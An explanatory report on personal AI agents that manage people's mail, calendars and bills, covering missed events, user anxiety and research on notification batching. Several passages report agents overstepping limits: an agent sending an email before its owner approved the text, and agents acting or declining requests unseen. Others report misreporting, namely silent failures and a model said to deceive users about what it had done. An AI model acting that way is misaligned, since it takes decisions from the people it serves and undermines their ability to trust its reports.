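# AI agents that handle personal affairs: missed events, anxiety and human attention

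## What does it mean to hand one's affairs to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. A personal agent acts for one person and has access to that person's mail, calendar, accounts or devices. In one morning it might answer the dentist, pay the electricity bill, return a pair of shoes and move a meeting, and its owner might learn of this from a few lines on a phone or not at all. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to watch, decide or act on one's behalf. People have long delegated in this way to secretaries, spouses and banks' standing orders. In 2026 several companies began offering free or cheap software to take over much of this work at once.

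Someone who hands their mail to an AI agent and stops reading it knows only what the agent passes on, and some users worry about that. How justified the worry is depends on how often agents leave things out, whether anyone notices, and how much a person can check before the agent stops saving any effort. The products are so new that there is little direct evidence about them, and much of the relevant evidence comes from older experiments on phone notifications, automation and automatic payment.

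### Watching, deciding, acting and reporting

Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, makes the usual distinction between a chatbot, which might draft an email, and an agent, which can find the relevant information, write the email and send it. This distinction is correct but omits the change that matters most for attention, which is who starts the work. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, describes setting up one of OpenAI's new personal agents for his business. At first he didn't see what was new, because he already used AI with access to his documents, correspondence and calendar, and could already automate recurring tasks. After a few days he concluded that the difference was a move from conversations to responsibilities. In a conversation, the person starts the exchange, gives direction and decides when to return, whereas an agent with a responsibility remains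 responsible for the matter in between.

A mail filter also runs automatically on every incoming message. But it only sorts messages within one mailbox, using a rule or a score, and whatever it sets aside stays in a folder, so it does not reply to the sender or pay an invoice.

A personal agent watches a stream of events, decides which of them matter, acts on some and reports on some. No filter or chatbot does all four. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example that involves all of them. The agent notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Other purchases presumably changed price in the same weeks by amounts too small to bother with, and the point of having the agent is that the owner doesn't hear about those.

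Scheduled tasks are a halfway case. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes tasks that run at set times or when some event occurs, such as checking a set of dashboards each morning and sending a summary of what changed. The person still names the thing to watch, whereas a personal agent can pick out matters that its owner never mentioned. Both kinds of product tend to report through a digest, a summary of many events delivered at a set time in place of separate alerts. Bhatia gets one every morning, listing the emails and errands that need his attention before work, and reads it instead of his whole inbox.

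### What people could use in late 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that is free for most purposes, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat window much like a text thread, backed by an agent that is more proactive and runs for longer than a typical chatbot. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent keeps working after its owner closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, such as to send an email or buy something. Owners choose how much access it gets, and can let it read their mail but not send any.

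Muse is also the agent with the best usage figures. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. According to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), Zuckerberg said about 25% of them used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. He also said that connecting the agent to email and calendars was one of its popular uses.

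The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives an earlier count, from internal data a few weeks after the launch. More than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. So perhaps a million people a week were using an agent without asking it for anything. The figures do not show what these people were doing, but they may have been reading what Muse had sent them.

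OpenAI presented its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Each Dot has a computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Among individual subscribers, only those on the $100-a-month plan could have one at first. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI gave no number of users in its announcement. The closest figure, from a press briefing, is more than 100 million paying ChatGPT subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That total includes business customers and is at most an upper limit on how many people could turn on a Dot.

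Instinct, from a startup of the same name, works by text message or phone call. According to its Product Hunt listing, it connects to email, messaging, calendar, screen, audio and location. The company-research site Sacra says its target customers are founders, investors, executives and affluent consumers who might otherwise rely on a human assistant. When the technology news site SiliconANGLE covered Instinct, people could join only from a waitlist or by invitation from an existing customer. There is no public count of its customers.

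OpenClaw differs from the other agents because no company runs it for its users. It is free, open-source software that runs on the owner's machine, and Scientific American's *OpenClaw* mentions that many people install it on small desktop computers that they leave on around the clock. Its first code dates from 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026 it had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Willison (2026), and *OpenClaw*, an overview page in an online guide to agents, gives a figure of 373,000 for May. Stars are bookmarks, so they show that programmers are interested in the software but not whether anyone uses it to handle their mail.

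People mostly give these agents dull tasks. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* opens with Megan Roszak, a business founder and mother of twins in San Francisco, who has an agent called Fo return her online purchases. She used to leave such returns undone, and she got $250 back. Fo also booked an appointment with her electric company, which saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. She needed to know only the result of each errand. The difficulty starts when an agent handles everything that comes in, including things its owner would have wanted to know about.

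### Three ways to miss an event

Helen is an invented but ordinary user with a job, two children at school and a rented flat. Her agent reads 200 messages a day, keeps her calendar and pays her bills. Each morning it sends her a digest of about ten lines. One Tuesday the school announces that the children must be collected at noon on Thursday instead of three. Helen finds out at half past twelve on Thursday, when the school calls.

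This is a missed event, meaning something that mattered to the person but that they did not learn about in time to respond. It could have happened in three ways.

The agent may never have detected the announcement. Perhaps the school put it in an app the agent cannot access, or on paper in a schoolbag. If Helen runs her agent on a computer at home, the computer may have been off. It is also hard for an agent to detect that something expected has not happened. When a shop fails to send a promised refund, for example, no message arrives for the agent to read. Agent makers know about this problem. Sacra describes Instinct as monitoring unfinished obligations and contacting the user about a dropped email thread or a stalled plan.

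Alternatively, the agent may have detected the announcement but judged it unimportant. The new time was in the fourth paragraph of a newsletter, below the cake sale, and the agent may have treated the whole message as routine. In another version, which is easy to overlook, the agent saw that the message mattered but thought it could wait, and included it in Friday's digest, by which time Helen already knew.

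Or the agent did report it, but Helen did not take it in. It was the seventh line of Wednesday morning's report, between a parcel and a dental check-up, and she read it on a crowded train. People can also stop paying attention to reports gradually. Andy Matuschak, who designs and studies software, writes in his notes on one proactive assistant that he imagines he would soon start ignoring its messages after a handful of weak suggestions. This is one person's guess about himself, but it illustrates how that can happen.

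Helen could not have told these cases apart on Thursday, because in each one she did not know about the event. But they need different fixes. Better judgment by the agent would not help if the announcement was on a sheet of paper in a schoolbag. Reporting more of what it saw would have prevented the newsletter mistake, but it would also have made the digest longer and moved the item on the seventh line to the seventeenth. Reading the agent's records would not settle every case either. Meta promises Muse's owners a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do, but an announcement that never reached the agent would not appear in it.

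Two terms from the study of detection help distinguish the agent's failures from Helen's. A miss is an important event that the agent did not report, either because it never detected the event or misjudged it. A false alarm is an alert about something unimportant. In the version with the crowded train, Helen missed the event even though the agent reported it, so it does not count as a miss in this sense.

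Reducing an agent's false alarms tends to increase its misses, and the trade-off is hard to manage at 200 messages a day. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that 5 of Helen's 200 daily messages matter, and that her agent reports 95% of those but also wrongly reports 5% of the other 195. She gets 14 or 15 alerts a day, about 10 of them false alarms, and the agent still misses something important about once every four days. False alarms outnumber correct alerts by about two to one because so many more of her messages are unimportant. If she makes the agent stricter, so that it wrongly reports only 1% of the unimportant messages but catches only 80% of the important ones, the alerts fall to about 6 a day and the misses rise to one a day.

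### Two worries

A person in Helen's position can worry that something happened without her knowing, for example that the school wrote, the landlord gave notice or the internet company raised its price. She can also worry that the agent itself sent, bought or deleted something in her name without her seeing it.

The first worry is close to what psychologists call the fear of missing out, or FoMO, the worry that something important or rewarding is happening without one's knowledge. People mostly use the term for parties and social media, where the thing missed is a pleasure, but with a personal agent it is more often a deadline. "AI FoMO" often refers to a different fear, that of falling behind other people or firms in using AI. Someone who has never used an agent can suffer badly from that fear, and Helen, who has handed over nearly everything, may not suffer from it at all.

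The second worry is that an agent will act without its owner's approval. This happened to Bhatia during his month with Instinct. He was using the agent to draft a reply to a company's press representative and was still working out what he wanted to say when Instinct sent the email, without his explicit approval of the final text. Nothing bad came of it, and he has since told the agent always to ask. The same worry keeps some people from starting to use agents. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love help with mail and bills but fears that agents could be taken advantage of or could go beyond what their owners tell them to do.

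An agent may also fail to do something and report that it did. This is a silent failure, an error that gives no visible sign, so the work looks finished and correct. If Helen's agent lists the rent as paid when it is not, her digest looks the same as if the rent had been paid. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, reports that the day before Dots was unveiled, OpenAI announced it was scrapping another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots ran on a different model, which OpenAI described as much better aligned.

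People usually propose oversight as the remedy for the second worry, meaning that a person checks the agent's work closely enough to find and correct errors. Pressing "approve" without reading does not count, but people who get many such requests may start doing it, a habit known as approval fatigue. A person checking what an agent did can start from the records, since a sent email usually leaves a copy and a purchase leaves a line on a bank statement. There is no such record to start from with the first worry, that the agent missed something important. To be sure it hadn't, Helen would have to read the 200 messages herself and also look in the schoolbag.

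One event can set off both worries. When Platformer's Casey Newton tried out a Dot, it declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule. The request was an event in the world, and the refusal was an act of the agent. An owner who heard of neither would have lost the chance to move the other appointment and would not know that the agent had refused a producer in their name. The same can happen with bills. If Helen's internet company raises its price and her agent pays the new amount on time, the agent has made no mistake in paying, but she may go a year without knowing that she could have switched.

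In that case she lacks situation awareness, a term that researchers use of pilots and other operators of complex systems. It means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For the internet bill, that would be seeing that the amount went up, realising that an introductory discount had ended, and expecting to pay the higher amount every month. A line in the digest reading "internet bill paid, $74" shows her the increase only if she remembers what she used to pay, and someone who has not paid a bill herself for a year may well not remember. This is part of a wider difficulty that researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people become less able to understand a system and step in after a machine has taken over the work.

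## Are people who use agents anxious about what they do not see?

Some are, but nearly all the worry that researchers have recorded so far is about what agents do, such as sending an email too soon, rather than what they leave out. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines. In one, researchers watched students use it for the first time. In the other, they collected what its users wrote about it online. The remaining evidence consists of reactions to imagined agents, a handful of polls, and people's own accounts.

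### An email sent too soon

In a study from July, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. In a session of about 45 minutes, each student had the agent find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two busy days, and pick out the right file to hand in for a graded assignment. After each task the students gave ratings from 1 to 5 on seven questions and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky. These are the average ratings on four of the questions:

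| Task | How well it succeeded | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Choose the file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

In the email task, this version of OpenClaw sent the message without showing a draft. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. Few wanted the agent to ask first in the file task, even though handing in the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, so high stakes alone don't explain the difference. There, the agent only named a file, and the student could open it before submitting anything.

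Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction to the email "delegation regret". Users feel it when an agent goes further than they would have allowed, whether or not it made a mistake. The researchers distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows a bad result, and from "automation surprise", an aviation research term for pilots' confusion when cockpit automation does something correct that they didn't expect. A student with delegation regret understands what the agent did and thinks the result was reasonably good. One wrote that sending an email unchecked might be risky, "but it did a good job with the information provided".

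Another student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped before sending it, in case there was context to add or leave out. "Unauthorised" is an awkward word for this, because the task was to write and send an email. The students seem to have wanted a second chance to approve the email, after reading the text.

In a milder case, during the planning task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without telling anyone, and eight students wrote that this surprised them. The file was harmless, but one student complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. In the deadline task, several students were uneasy that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to the question. Here the students did object to something they hadn't seen, but it was again something the agent had done.

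Eighteen of the 20 participants thought OpenClaw was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but nobody refused to use it. Asked whether they would use it in future with the right safeguards, they gave an average agreement of 4.45 out of 5. The safeguard they asked for most was a better preview before the agent acts.

The result for the email is convincing but fairly narrow. Students had to write down something confusing or risky, so only their agreement on one answer is informative. They also gave the email the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so part of their discomfort may have come from the email itself. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account, so Pochampally and colleagues think real stakes would provoke a stronger reaction. That seems plausible to me for emails to real professors, but people who have just answered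 a question about risk may also object to things that wouldn't bother them at home.

A more basic limit is that each task ended within minutes. OpenClaw wasn't monitoring anyone's mail in the background, so no student could find out a week later that it had passed over a letter. A missed event like Helen's could not have happened, so the study cannot show whether people worry about one.

### What OpenClaw's users wrote on Reddit

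People who have used an agent for weeks have had more opportunity to miss something. In September 2026, Ma, Yang and colleagues published *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, an analysis of what such people had written on Reddit between 31 January and 26 April. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to pick out first-person accounts from 1.1 million posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw. For each account, the model chose the value the writer cared about most from a list of 21, and judged whether the writer was getting it. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 also described an outcome of using the agent.

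Overall, the writers were getting what they cared about in 54.6% of posts. The rate was higher in posts about what the agent had delivered, at 76.1% for time saved or lost and 67.7% for whether a task got done. It was 34.7% for costs and 29.4% for supervision workload, the effort of watching, checking and managing the agent. In posts about how the writer felt, which Ma and colleagues call affective response, the rate was about 43%, calculated from the published totals.

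Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values writers cared about into six groups, and supervision did badly in every group, with a rate below half. They conclude that supervision is a drawback of delegating itself, whichever checks a person sets up. But people may write about supervision mainly when it annoys them. Someone who glances at the agent's log each evening and finds nothing wrong has little reason to post about it, so the 1,914 posts about supervision cannot show how many such people there are.

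The users were most positive about autonomy, meaning the person's own ability to pursue their goals. It was also the most common value, with 14,554 posts, about 85% of them positive. Of the posts about reviewability, a group of values that covers seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does, 53.9% were positive. Among those mainly about the writer's feelings, only 30.1% were.

The posts that Ma and colleagues quote mostly suggest that this last figure reflects something other than anxiety about not being able to see. Users liked having a record to read afterwards, and one called a clear view of the agent's steps "a huge sanity saver". They disliked requests for permission that came at the wrong moment. One user kept getting requests about things they had already told the agent to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval requests never appeared.

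The value closest to this section's question is calmness, which Ma and colleagues define in their instructions to the model as a composed state, free from unnecessary interruption, anxiety or mental overload. It seems to have come up rarely, since the coders agreed on no case of it in a sample of 400 posts that the team used to develop its categories. The team reports a single success rate for calmness, autonomy and human welfare together. At 77.3%, it is the highest of the six groups' rates, but autonomy accounts for most of the group's posts. The published totals imply a rate of only about 40% for calmness and welfare combined.

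Ma and colleagues illustrate calmness with a post from a user who complained that their agent sent a Telegram message after every run, even when it had found nothing new. A quieter agent would have been better for this user, but silence would have made it harder to tell a run that found nothing from a run that never happened.

Other users had been told too little, particularly about money. One discovered that OpenClaw was checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled, and that each check was billed at the price of a fairly expensive model. Another had "no visibility into cost until the bill arrived". Of the 18 parts of the agent that the study distinguishes, the one that tracks what a run consumes had the lowest success rate, 35.3%. These users learned late about something that mattered to them, but it was the agent's own activity, so their complaint belongs with the worry about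 what agents do.

In a few posts, users come closer to worrying about what an agent doesn't report. One user wrote that free models "don't always fail loudly" and would hand over a placeholder and move on. Another described an agent that started a job and then stopped giving feedback, so the user couldn't tell whether it had finished or run into trouble. These posts are still about jobs the users had assigned, but when an agent reads and dismisses a message from a school, the user doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

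The percentages count posts, not people, and one user may have written dozens. The writers were early adopters of software that takes some skill to install. Human coders checked a sample of the labels, but they saw the model's answers before giving their own. The model's labels were least reliable for rare categories. No category covered missed events, so the model would probably have put a post about an appointment missed because of OpenClaw under dependability or transparency, with posts about crashes and unreadable logs.

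### People who felt relieved

Some people want an agent so that they don't have to keep watch themselves. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) studied agents that would manage a person's privacy across many apps, for example by deleting old posts or hiding them from the public. They interviewed 12 people who were already concerned about their privacy, designed nine imaginary agents in response, and showed each of 116 other people in the United States three of the designs as short illustrated stories.

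The three most popular designs all cleaned up information that people had already shared. Two of them worked without supervision, and the third asked its user to confirm key decisions. A design that only sent a regular summary of what its user had shared came fifth and was rated less effective. Several participants said that an agent would give them "peace of mind". One had found it stressful to edit privacy settings by hand. Another welcomed a monthly summary because they used so many apps that it was "easy to lose track of what I've shared and where".

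One participant also worried that an agent controlling all their social media posts would have "too much power", and another pointed out that a hacker who got into it would find everything in one place. One comment was about omission. A participant feared that an AI designed to explain apps' privacy policies in simple language "would lose some words", and that those might be the important ones.

This study is better evidence of what people hope for than of how they would feel after a month of using an agent. Nobody in the survey had to rely on a real one, and in every story the agent had solved the problem by the end. In one story, a man called Peter "can stay fully aware of all shared data" however his preferences change. Relief is a reasonable response to an agent that always works.

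The interviews show how little people were keeping track of before any agent was involved. One woman said she had so many apps that it was hard to be actively concerned about all of them. When she looked through her accounts for the study, she found old addresses she had forgotten living at.

Desai (2026), who uses an agent, writes in *My AI agent is making me lamer* that her inbox is now almost always empty and that she no longer overlooks emails or other messages. In the past, she says, she would have seen the poster for a Broadway play with an actress she loves, missed the run and regretted it. The agent has eased this ordinary fear of missing out, but she is uneasy about how much she relies on AI and how inward her life has become.

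Bhatia, whose agent sent an email before he had approved it, had been too busy with work and his coming wedding to get to many of his important emails. The morning summary replaced an inbox he was already neglecting. He describes worries about the unapproved email, the agent's access to his private messages, and the data it keeps after he disconnects his account. The mother of twins whom CBS News interviewed had also not been doing her returns before she handed them to an agent.

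Three people are too few to show what most users feel, and people who write or talk to reporters about their agents are likely to have strong opinions about them. But these three cases do show why an agent that misses things may still leave someone less worried. Bhatia's agent could overlook an important email every week, and he might still see more of his important mail than he did before. Someone who used to read every email would judge the agent by a much higher standard.

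How calm or uneasy people feel is also weak evidence of whether something has gone wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study of people doing work tasks with AI, participants who were more comfortable delegating tended to finish more confident in the result, with a strong correlation of 0.68, but their work was no more complete or valid. The least comfortable participant, a designer working outside their expertise, disliked having to ask the AI to do things but felt there was no choice.

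### What the polls asked

Polls reach far more people, but most respondents have probably never used a personal agent. It is hard to tell how many have. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 American adults in which 68% said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% used agentic AI. The two articles appeared five weeks apart, and many people in the first survey were presumably counting chatbots.

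With that caution, the polls are consistent with the student study. The fraud-prevention company SEON ran the first survey, in which half of the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even to complete a purchase they had asked for. The figure was 65% among baby boomers and 34% among millennials. In the second survey, 40% would let agents act for them, though only 18% called agents a good idea. Hale (2026) reports in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* that one in ten consumers trust agents to complete transactions without approval. According to the same article's headline, 74% trust a personal agent more than their best friend, which suggests that the answers depend heavily on the question. Companies with an interest in the subject commission many such polls, and SEON sells protection against the kind of fraud its respondents feared.

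The most relevant recent poll from the Pew Research Center, which has no product to sell, covers only healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found them generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, but largely opposed to it operating without human oversight. In a 2025 Pew survey about daily life more generally, half of the respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and a majority wanted more control over how it was used in their own lives.

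*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of what people would hand over. It asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 imagined tasks in nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than anything related to their health. In their written answers, many were happy for an agent to do most of a task as long as they kept some involvement or the final decision. That fits the students' reaction to the email, even though email is also communication. An agent that drafted the email and waited for their approval would have suited these respondents, and probably the students too.

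These polls measured whether people would let an agent act, and sometimes whether they would let it spend their money, but not whether they would worry about something the agent had failed to tell them. A small reader poll beside Bhatia's article also left this out. Readers were asked what was scariest about AI agents and could choose from access to private data, acting without approval, making mistakes and becoming dependent.

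### The worry that nobody has measured

No study found so far measures agent users' anxiety about missed events on a validated scale, meaning a set of questions tested to make sure it measures what researchers intend. Pochampally and colleagues wrote their own questions, one for each thing they wanted to measure, because they knew of no existing questionnaire that was detailed enough. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) adapts questions from earlier research, but the negative ones are about privacy, unclear decisions and risk in general. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent users, covers failures they have experienced, not what they worry about between failures.

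The student study, the Reddit posts, the polls and Bhatia's account all show people sharing Helen's worry that an agent will do something in her name without her approval. There is only slight evidence of her other worry, that something happened and she never heard about it, such as the participant who feared that an AI would lose the important words.

That doesn't mean the first worry is rare. Researchers have mostly asked about actions, which are easier to complain about. The students knew within minutes that their email had gone out. Someone whose agent has skipped a letter has nothing to report until the consequences arrive, and may never connect them with the agent. A better test would follow people for several months after they stop reading their own mail, and regularly ask how often they wonder what they have missed and how often they check the inbox.

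## Do people worry more or less when something else keeps watch?

No one has yet measured whether people worry more or less when a personal agent keeps watch. Researchers have studied the question with phones that stop announcing messages and insulin pumps that adjust their own doses. People mostly become more afraid of missing something when notifications stop, but people with diabetes mostly feel less distressed, or no different, when the pump takes over. One likely reason for the difference is that a silent phone leaves its owner to do all the monitoring, while the pump does some of it. A personal agent also does some of the monitoring, but it decides what to tell its owner.

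### Three batches a day, or nothing

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) came closest to comparing a digest with silence. The researchers recruited smartphone owners in India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had them install an app that could hold notifications back. After a normal week, they randomly assigned each person to one of four two-week schedules: notifications as usual, a batch every hour, a batch at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, or no notifications at all. Everyone could still open any app to check for messages. Participants answered questions about their day each evening, and the results cover 237 people.

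The table shows how much each group differed from the people who got notifications as usual. The differences are given as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect.

| Measure | Hourly batches | Three batches a day | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | −0.12 | −0.56 | 0.07 |
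| Anxiety | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Phone-related fear of missing out | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Inattention | −0.16 | −0.65 | 0.10 |
| Productivity, as people rated it | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Phone unlocks per day | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.30 |

With three batches, every difference except the one in anxiety was statistically significant. With no notifications, only the increases in anxiety and fear of missing out were significant, and with hourly batches, no difference was significant. People on three batches unlocked their phones about 37 times a day, compared with 57 for people with the usual notifications.

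The paper's abstract contradicts itself about productivity. One sentence says the three-batch group felt more productive, and the next lists lower productivity among the results. The detailed scores support the first claim, since the group rated its productivity at 3.97 out of 5, against 3.45 in the usual group. The text also says at one point that stress was greater with three batches, although the stress scores were lower. One of the researchers later summarized the findings in *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, which describes the three-batch group as more productive and less stressed.

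Fear of missing out and anxiety did not always rise together. Each evening people rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were missing important notifications. The average was 2.74 with the usual notifications, 3.47 with none and 3.62 with three batches. Although the three-batch group felt they were missing at least as much as the group with none, they were not noticeably more anxious than usual. Perhaps people find it easier to miss a notification when they know they will see it within a few hours.

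The numbers are less reliable than they look. The researchers excluded another 108 people who started the experiment but answered too few of the surveys. They also compared the groups on more than two dozen measures without adjusting for the chance that some would differ by luck. The app did not let people change their notification schedule, and Fitz and colleagues suspect that this added to the anxiety of the group with no notifications. If so, the experiment would overstate how anxious people feel when they choose to go without notifications.

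A study of email found a weaker version of the same result. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to check their email three times a day for one week and as often as they could for another, in random order. Participants averaged 4.7 checks a day in the limited week and 12.5 in the other. They felt less stressed day to day in the limited week (d = 0.37), but the difference in average ratings was small, at 1.46 against 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4. When they looked back over each week as a whole, they rated the two as equally stressful, and they felt no more productive in either.

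Kushlev and Dunn acknowledge that the stress result could be a fluke because they used so many measures. They had also advertised for people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email and had some freedom in when they read it. The participants received and answered about as many emails in both weeks, so they seem to have lost little by checking less often. But they still read their own mail and only gave up looking at it all day.

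### A week without notifications, and a day

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a preregistered randomised trial from the University of Amsterdam, appears at first not to repeat these benefits. It tested the effect of turning off push notifications for a week and logged the phone use of all 205 participants. Turning notifications off changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they spent on them, regardless of their general tendency to fear missing out. They felt no more productive, no less distracted and no more in control. However, checking felt less like a habit, and fear of missing out increased.

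Fitz and colleagues found something similar in their randomised experiment in India. People who received no notifications also worried more about missing things and showed no reliable drop in phone use. The benefits in that experiment came from delivering notifications in three batches a day, which the Amsterdam trial, also randomised, did not test.

Shorter experiments show more favourable results for turning notifications off. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2016) had 30 volunteers turn off notifications on all their devices for one working day and compared it with a normal one. People felt less distracted and more productive, but they also worried more about missing notifications (2.9 out of 5, against 1.8) and felt less connected to their friends. Stress was 2.0 on both days. Pielot and Rello's explanation is that people had less stress from interruptions and more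 from the fear of missing something, in proportions that varied from person to person.

Some of the worry was justified. Eight of the 30 participants reported missing something important or urgent, though one example was a group chat about when to sign a birthday card. Another participant feared missing a delivery driver's call. Much of the worry was about how other people would react. One participant forgot to answer a friend, the friend got angry, and the participant kept their phone in hand all afternoon. Participants whose friends already knew they were slow to reply had little trouble.

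The volunteers may also have been calmer than most people. Pielot and Rello had planned a full week without notifications, but so many people refused that they cut it to a day. Three people still declined because they were expected to be reachable for work. Two years later, 13 of the 22 participants who had planned to cut back on notifications had done so.

Ohly and Bastin (2023), in *Effects of task interruptions caused by notifications from communication applications*, also ran a one-day experiment, with 247 people, about half of whom turned notifications off. This group reported less strain and better performance. The effect on performance depended on fear of missing out, and Ohly and Bastin recommend cutting notifications especially for employees who have little of it. The Amsterdam trial found no such dependence, but it measured phone use over a week, not performance on one day. People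 in a one-day experiment also know exactly what they have given up and that they will have it back the next day.

Keystroke records give better evidence about work. In *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues, 2026), 22 students in an introductory programming course did some assignments with phone notifications blocked and some with them on. The researchers counted a break whenever a student stopped typing for at least five minutes. On average, students took about 19% fewer breaks with notifications blocked, but their breaks were just as long. Fourteen students took fewer breaks, and the other eight took as many or more. Eddington and colleagues wonder whether fear of missing out explains the results for those eight, but they did not measure it, and with so few students some of the difference between the two groups could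 be chance.

The effect of losing notifications also depends on what else people lose with them. Georgetown University's *Digital Detoxes Work. Here's What Reduced Screen Time Can Do For You* describes a study in which nearly 500 people agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while still receiving calls and texts. On average they felt less anxious, even though only about a quarter kept the block on for the required ten days. Anyone with an urgent message could still reach them, but they also halved their screen time, so the improvement may have come from less scrolling.

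*Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness*, a before-and-after study, reports that fear of missing out fell among 61 people who gave up social media for a week. One participant thought notifications made the feeling worse, although they probably weren't missing anything. Hearing less is unlikely to help in the same way with a landlord's letter, which matters just as much whether or not the recipient knows about it.

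The worry may wear off. All these experiments were short, and Pielot and Rello expected the effects to change as people got used to silence. In *Smartphone Restriction and Its Effect on Subjective Withdrawal Related Scores*, fear of missing out was highest at the first of nine measurements and then declined. But it declined about as much among the 60 people who used their phones normally as among the 67 whose use was restricted, so the restriction may not have caused the decline.

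### Uncertainty and checking

According to the usual explanation, silence makes people check their phones because not knowing whether a message has come is mildly unpleasant. Looking settles the question and relieves the feeling, which makes people more likely to look the next time the feeling returns. It soon does, since a message could arrive a minute after they put the phone away.

A phone with its sound on breaks this loop without anyone having to look. If it rings for every message, silence means that no message has arrived, whereas a muted phone is silent either way. Mengqi Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, who studied muted phones, offer a similar explanation. They write that "sound and vibration cues of notifications assuage users' uncertainty" (quoted in The Star, *Putting your phone on silent can increase stress, not lessen it*, 2022).

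According to Penn State's *Turning phones on silent may increase phone checking*, people with silent phones checked them 98.2 times a day on average, against 52.9 times for people with sound and vibration on. Among people who scored high on fear of missing out, those with phones on vibrate checked about 50 times a day, and those with phones on silent about 120. But the study's design makes these numbers much weaker evidence that silencing a phone increases checking. The 138 participants had chosen their own settings, and only 8.7% of them, or about 12 people, kept their phones on silent (Medical Xpress, 2022). People who already check constantly may mute their phones because they will see every message anyway.

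Other research gives some support for the loop. *The relationship between fear of missing out and mobile phone addiction* cites earlier research in which people who feared missing out tried to calm that fear by repeatedly checking social media. In Pielot and Rello's interviews, 12 of the 30 participants said they had checked more than usual on the day without notifications, and two said they had checked about every half hour.

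Yet the trials that logged phone use do not show the increase in checking that the loop would produce. In the Amsterdam trial, fear of missing out rose and checking stayed the same. In the Indian experiment, people whose notifications came in three batches felt they were missing more, but unlocked their phones a third less often than people with the usual notifications. A fixed schedule may help because someone who knows at two o'clock that everything will arrive at three has less to gain from looking.

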